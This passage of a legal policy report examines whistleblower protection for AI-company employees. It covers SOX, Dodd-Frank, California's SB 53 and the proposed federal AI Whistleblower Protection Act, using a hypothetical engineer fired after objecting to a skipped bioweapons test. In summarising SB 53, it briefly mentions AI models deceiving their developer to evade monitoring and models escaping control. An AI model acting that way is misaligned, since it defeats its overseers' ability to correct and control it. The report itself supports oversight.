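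Unlike Reilly, Thomas could describe how a false number might get into the accounts unnoticed. Reilly worked on systems that handled financial data but did not show how their faults would lead to fraud. The decision against him is not binding precedent. Its reasoning is also open to criticism, because the court repeatedly asked how the company's conduct was fraud, although SOX also covers violations of SEC rules that involve no fraud. Choate's *Cybersecurity Issues Continue to Require Great Care, Despite Recent Whistleblower Case Dismissal*, written for employers, called the ruling a useful win but still urged caution.

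Later decisions suggest that using the vocabulary of accounting controls is not enough to support a SOX claim. In 2023 the Eleventh Circuit, which hears appeals from Marra's court, rejected a claim by an Office Depot analyst responsible for data integrity. He had reported two possible errors in an internal measure of savings but had not shown that it was reasonable to believe they violated SOX, according to Proskauer's *Eleventh Circuit Affirms Rejection of Employee's SOX Claim*. Proskauer reports that the Administrative Review Board also ruled against a Walmart estimator who had described the cancellation of some software licenses as an "internal controls" problem.

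Zuckerman Law responded to the *Reilly* decision in a post that appears to date from 2021. The firm concedes that courts are divided. It even overstates how far the decision goes against its own position, describing it as a general rule against protecting reports of security vulnerabilities. To support that position, the firm cites a 2011 Board decision, *Prioleau v. Sikorsky Aircraft*, and an SEC case against the educational publisher Pearson.

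The Pearson case supports a different and stronger argument, based on what a company tells its investors. In September 2018 Pearson learned of a serious flaw in its server software and received a fix, but did not install it until after discovering a data breach the following March. In July 2019 it told investors that a breach might happen, when one already had. The SEC took action over the misleading statements and the weak procedures behind them. An employee who complained in late 2018 about the missing fix would probably have had a weak SOX claim, but a complaint in July 2019 that the report to investors was false would have supported a much better one.

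### Campaigns to change the law

The firm has been more candid about these gaps in its lobbying than on its client pages. In 2017 Zuckerman and Dallas Hammer, who led the firm's cybersecurity work, urged the sponsor of H.R. 3806, a data-breach bill that Congress did not pass, to add protection against retaliation. They had found that many cybersecurity whistleblowers "have no recourse" when they lose their jobs, according to Zuckerman Law's *Whistleblower Law Firm Calls for Stronger Protections for Cybersecurity Whistleblowers*. On its page for potential clients, however, the firm says that SOX "absolutely can" protect such reports. Both statements can be true, but a worker deciding whether to speak up needs to hear about the gaps too.

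Zuckerman has also campaigned against the confidentiality terms he raised with the SEC in 2011. With the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that defends whistleblowers, he petitioned for a federal rule against employer agreements that gag workers. OSHA later issued guidance on such terms. This was less than the petition sought, because guidance is easier to withdraw than a rule and does not bind employers in the same way.

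He also chairs a committee at Taxpayers Against Fraud, a nonprofit that promotes whistleblower rewards, according to his biography in the National Law Review. The committee works to strengthen the SEC and CFTC reward programs, and Zuckerman does unpaid work on legislation and regulations for a coalition of whistleblower groups. His firm stands to gain when the reward programs grow. He also has experience with how they work, including the delays and technicalities that can cost a whistleblower an award.

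## Whistleblower law for AI employees and the firm's writing on it

Zuckerman Law appears to have published only one article on AI, *How to Report Cyber, AI, and Emerging Technologies Fraud*, which explains how to earn an SEC reward for reporting newer kinds of investor fraud. The article is undated, but the firm wrote it after February 20, 2025, when the SEC announced the enforcement unit it describes, and had posted it by October 19 of that year. The firm seems to have written nothing for employees who think an AI system is dangerous, and nothing on the two measures most relevant to them, California's SB 53 and the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. In January 2026, the firm listed six practice areas on its home page. None of them was AI, but an AI case could fall under several of them.

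### What the firm tells AI employees

The article covers the seven priorities of the SEC's Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit. One is fraud that uses AI, including "AI washing", or making false claims about a company's AI. The firm's examples include Delphia and Global Predictions, two investment advisers that settled SEC charges of misleading the public about their use of AI.

These examples illustrate the offense well, but the two companies paid a combined $400,000 in penalties, well below the $1 million threshold for a reward. The firm also describes a case about misleading disclosures by JPMorgan affiliates under the heading on takeovers of retail brokerage accounts, where it doesn't fit.

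The article briefly advises whistleblowers to talk to an experienced lawyer first, then submit a tip either through the SEC's website or by mailing or faxing its tip form. The article does not discuss retaliation, so an AI employee would learn how to seek a reward but not what to do if the company fires them.

The most useful example for an AI employee is the SEC's case against the founder of IRL, a private social media startup. The SEC alleged that the founder raised about $170 million by misrepresenting how the company had gained its users. Private companies can therefore commit securities fraud too, and an employee of a private AI company can report it to the SEC.

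### Other firms and the OpenAI complaint

Other whistleblower firms took up AI earlier. Lawyers at Katz Banks Kumin were writing about AI whistleblowers by September 2023 and later assessed SB 53 in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Blowing the Whistle as an AI Employee* recommends the SEC and CFTC programs. Its statement that no whistleblower law deals specifically with AI has been out of date since SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026.

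Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto also handled the best-known legal complaint by AI whistleblowers. In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign very broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms or lose their vested equity. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the terms would have stopped them from criticizing the company even using public facts. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign. OpenAI apologized and promised not to enforce the terms.

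That July, the firm filed a complaint with the SEC on behalf of OpenAI whistleblowers. They alleged that the company's agreements required workers to get its consent before giving confidential information to regulators, and to give up any whistleblower reward. The complaint relied on Rule 21F-17, a ban Zuckerman had sought in 2011 on impeding reports to the SEC. The rule applies to any "person", so it covered OpenAI even though the company was private. The whistleblowers did not need to show that the agreements had silenced anyone, since imposing such terms can by itself break the rule.

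The rule protects only communication with the SEC about possible securities violations, but 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had called in June for a "right to warn" about AI risks, many of which involve no illegal conduct.

The SEC has not publicly disclosed any action on the complaint, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports employees at frontier AI companies. OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from future contracts and released most former employees from theirs. Press coverage probably contributed more to this than the complaint, because OpenAI had begun to back down in May. Anthropic also removed such terms from its standard agreements.

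A similar complaint might get less attention today. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written for companies, reports that the SEC brought a record number of Rule 21F-17 cases in fiscal 2024 but has since given them less emphasis. Debevoise also reports that SEC whistleblower awards fell to $60 million in fiscal 2025, less than a quarter of the previous year's total. However, false claims about AI, the type of fraud Zuckerman Law's article points to, remain a priority for the SEC.

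### If a company skips a safety test

Suppose an engineer at a large AI developer in California tests new models for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company releases a model without running the bioweapons test. She emails her manager to object, and the company fires her. Her legal protection would depend largely on what the company had promised about testing, and to whom. Zuckerman Law has not published an analysis of such a case.

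**SOX.** The engineer could use SOX if she worked for a public company such as Meta or Microsoft, or for Google DeepMind, a subsidiary of the publicly traded Alphabet. OpenAI and Anthropic were private at the time of the 2024 dispute. SOX would directly cover either company's employees once its share registration with the SEC took effect.

Skipping a test does not by itself defraud shareholders or break an SEC rule. But if the company had told investors that it tests every model before release, her email could qualify as a report that this statement was false. Zuckerman Law's information security argument depends on the same kind of link to investors, and the cases that workers lost suggest that she should state that link explicitly in her email.

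The same false statement could support a tip to the SEC, and possibly a reward, even if the company were private. But Dodd-Frank would not protect her from retaliation, because she had told only her manager before the company fired her.

**The False Claims Act** becomes relevant if the company sold the model to a federal agency. Phillips & Cohen's *Whistleblowers and AI Same Old Issues* lists it among the main options for AI whistleblowers. If the contract required the test and the company hid that it had skipped it when claiming payment, she might have a qui tam case, and also a retaliation claim if her email was an attempt to stop the fraud. If no government money was involved, the act would not help her.

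**California Labor Code 1102.5**, the state's general whistleblower law, covers employees of private companies. It protects workers who have reasonable cause to believe that their employer is breaking a federal, state or local law and who report this to a government agency, a supervisor or someone at the company with authority to investigate. It applies even if reporting problems is part of the worker's job. This matters to safety testers because state laws do not consistently protect such reports, according to AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026).

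Until 2026, the engineer would have struggled to name a law the company broke by skipping the test. SB 53 now requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53 Creating New Requirements for Developers* explains. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. If the company promised the test in its framework, skipping it probably broke state law, and section 1102.5 would protect her email.

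SB 53 has its own whistleblower section, which protects "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk. The engineer would probably qualify because of her job. A salesperson who heard about the skipped test probably would not, but could still use section 1102.5.

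A covered employee can report a violation of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial" danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

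- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

The employee can report to the California attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The list does not include the press. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) notes that the law also forbids contracts that prevent these reports.

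Both California laws use the contributing-factor test, but even if the engineer's email was a protected report, she would still have to show that it contributed to her firing. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the decision was unrelated to her concerns and gave another reason, which she disputes.

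### If the company broke no law, or the worker is a contractor

If the company's framework had never mentioned this test and the company had misled nobody about it, SOX, the False Claims Act and section 1102.5 would probably not protect the engineer, and she would have little to tell the SEC. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the research organization Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), treats harm that breaks no law as a major gap in existing protection.

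SB 53 could still protect her, but she would need reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic danger. The missing test alone would be weak evidence, because it would show only that the company did not know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Her position would be much stronger if, for example, an earlier version had come close to failing the same test.

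A contractor would have fewer options, because section 1102.5 and SB 53 protect employees. But California treats many workers as employees even if their contracts call them contractors. A true contractor could still claim an SEC reward, and the False Claims Act protects contractors as well as employees from retaliation.

### Criticism of SB 53

LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds "a more mixed picture" than the law's headline provisions suggest. It says an ideal law would let anyone able to spot a serious AI risk report any reasonable concern without fear of retaliation. SB 53 limits both the people and the risks it covers.

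Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed which employees were eligible for protection. This limit is hard to justify on safety grounds, since an engineer on a product team may notice a dangerous behavior that the safety staff have missed. The threshold for risks also excludes an employee who believes a model will help someone kill 20 people, however strong the evidence.

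Some criticism of SB 53 overstates the law's limits. The act protects covered employees who report violations of the act itself as well as those who report catastrophic risk, although Katz Banks Kumin's lawyers wrote in Bloomberg Government that it protects only the latter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* correctly argues that workers would have to show more than a good-faith concern. They need reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, but they do not have to prove that the catastrophe would happen.

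Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Covered employees can use it to report catastrophic risks, and LawAI thinks all employees can most likely use it to report violations of the law. The channel could help a worker who is not ready to contact the government, but on a small team the details of a report may reveal who wrote it.

SB 53 also faces federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to K&L Gates' *AI in Healthcare Employee Whistleblower and Retaliation Complaints* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but the federal government can challenge such laws in court, and Congress can override them.

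### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Charles Grassley introduced the federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with five cosponsors from both parties. The bill would protect workers who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law had been broken. The wording resembles SB 53's, but a worker would not have to show a risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also cover reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology.

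Under S. 1792, workers could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could win back their jobs and double back pay, according to the bill's page on Legisletter, a bill tracker. The bill would also prevent companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

For the engineer, though, the bill could be weaker than California's law in one respect. It covers violations of federal law, but a company that ignores its SB 53 framework has broken state law. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) identify this gap in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. She would have to argue instead that skipping the test was a failure to respond to a specific danger, which is harder if nobody knows what the test would have found. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* proposes protecting reports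 that a company has ignored its own safety procedures. It cites OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni in 2024 as a case where this would have helped.

Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* reports that the original bill covers independent contractors, while Sayidali and colleagues say a later version added that protection. Sayidali and colleagues also point out that unpaid outside testers would get no protection, and that the bill does not clearly stop a company from taking back a whistleblower's equity. After Kokotajlo's experience, the equity gap looks like a serious omission, and Congress could fix it by adding a sentence to the bill.

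The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026. It was still in its first Senate committee in June, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical provisions as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. The full House and a Senate committee had passed their versions of the defense bill by mid-October, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). It is unclear whether either version includes the whistleblower amendment. AI safety legislation also met resistance in the Senate, where Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two bills in September, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

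### Trade secrets

AI companies have a reasonable objection to broad whistleblower rights. Their training methods and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, are extremely valuable, and details of a security flaw could help an attacker. A well-meaning worker might reveal any of these while reporting a minor or mistaken concern.

These laws protect reports to particular recipients, such as regulators and managers, and give no general right to publish company secrets. Federal trade secret law already makes a similar distinction. Section 7 of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which Phillips & Cohen cites, protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. California officials must also consider trade secrets before sharing a company's safety incident reports with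 other parts of government, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The 2016 act refers to suspected violations of law, so an engineer who gives the government trade secrets about a dangerous but lawful model could not safely rely on it. If she were a covered employee, SB 53 would prevent the company from using a confidentiality agreement to block a qualifying report. She could also reduce the risk by leaving out unnecessary technical details. To report a skipped test, she could start with the company's published framework and the model's release date, neither of which is secret.
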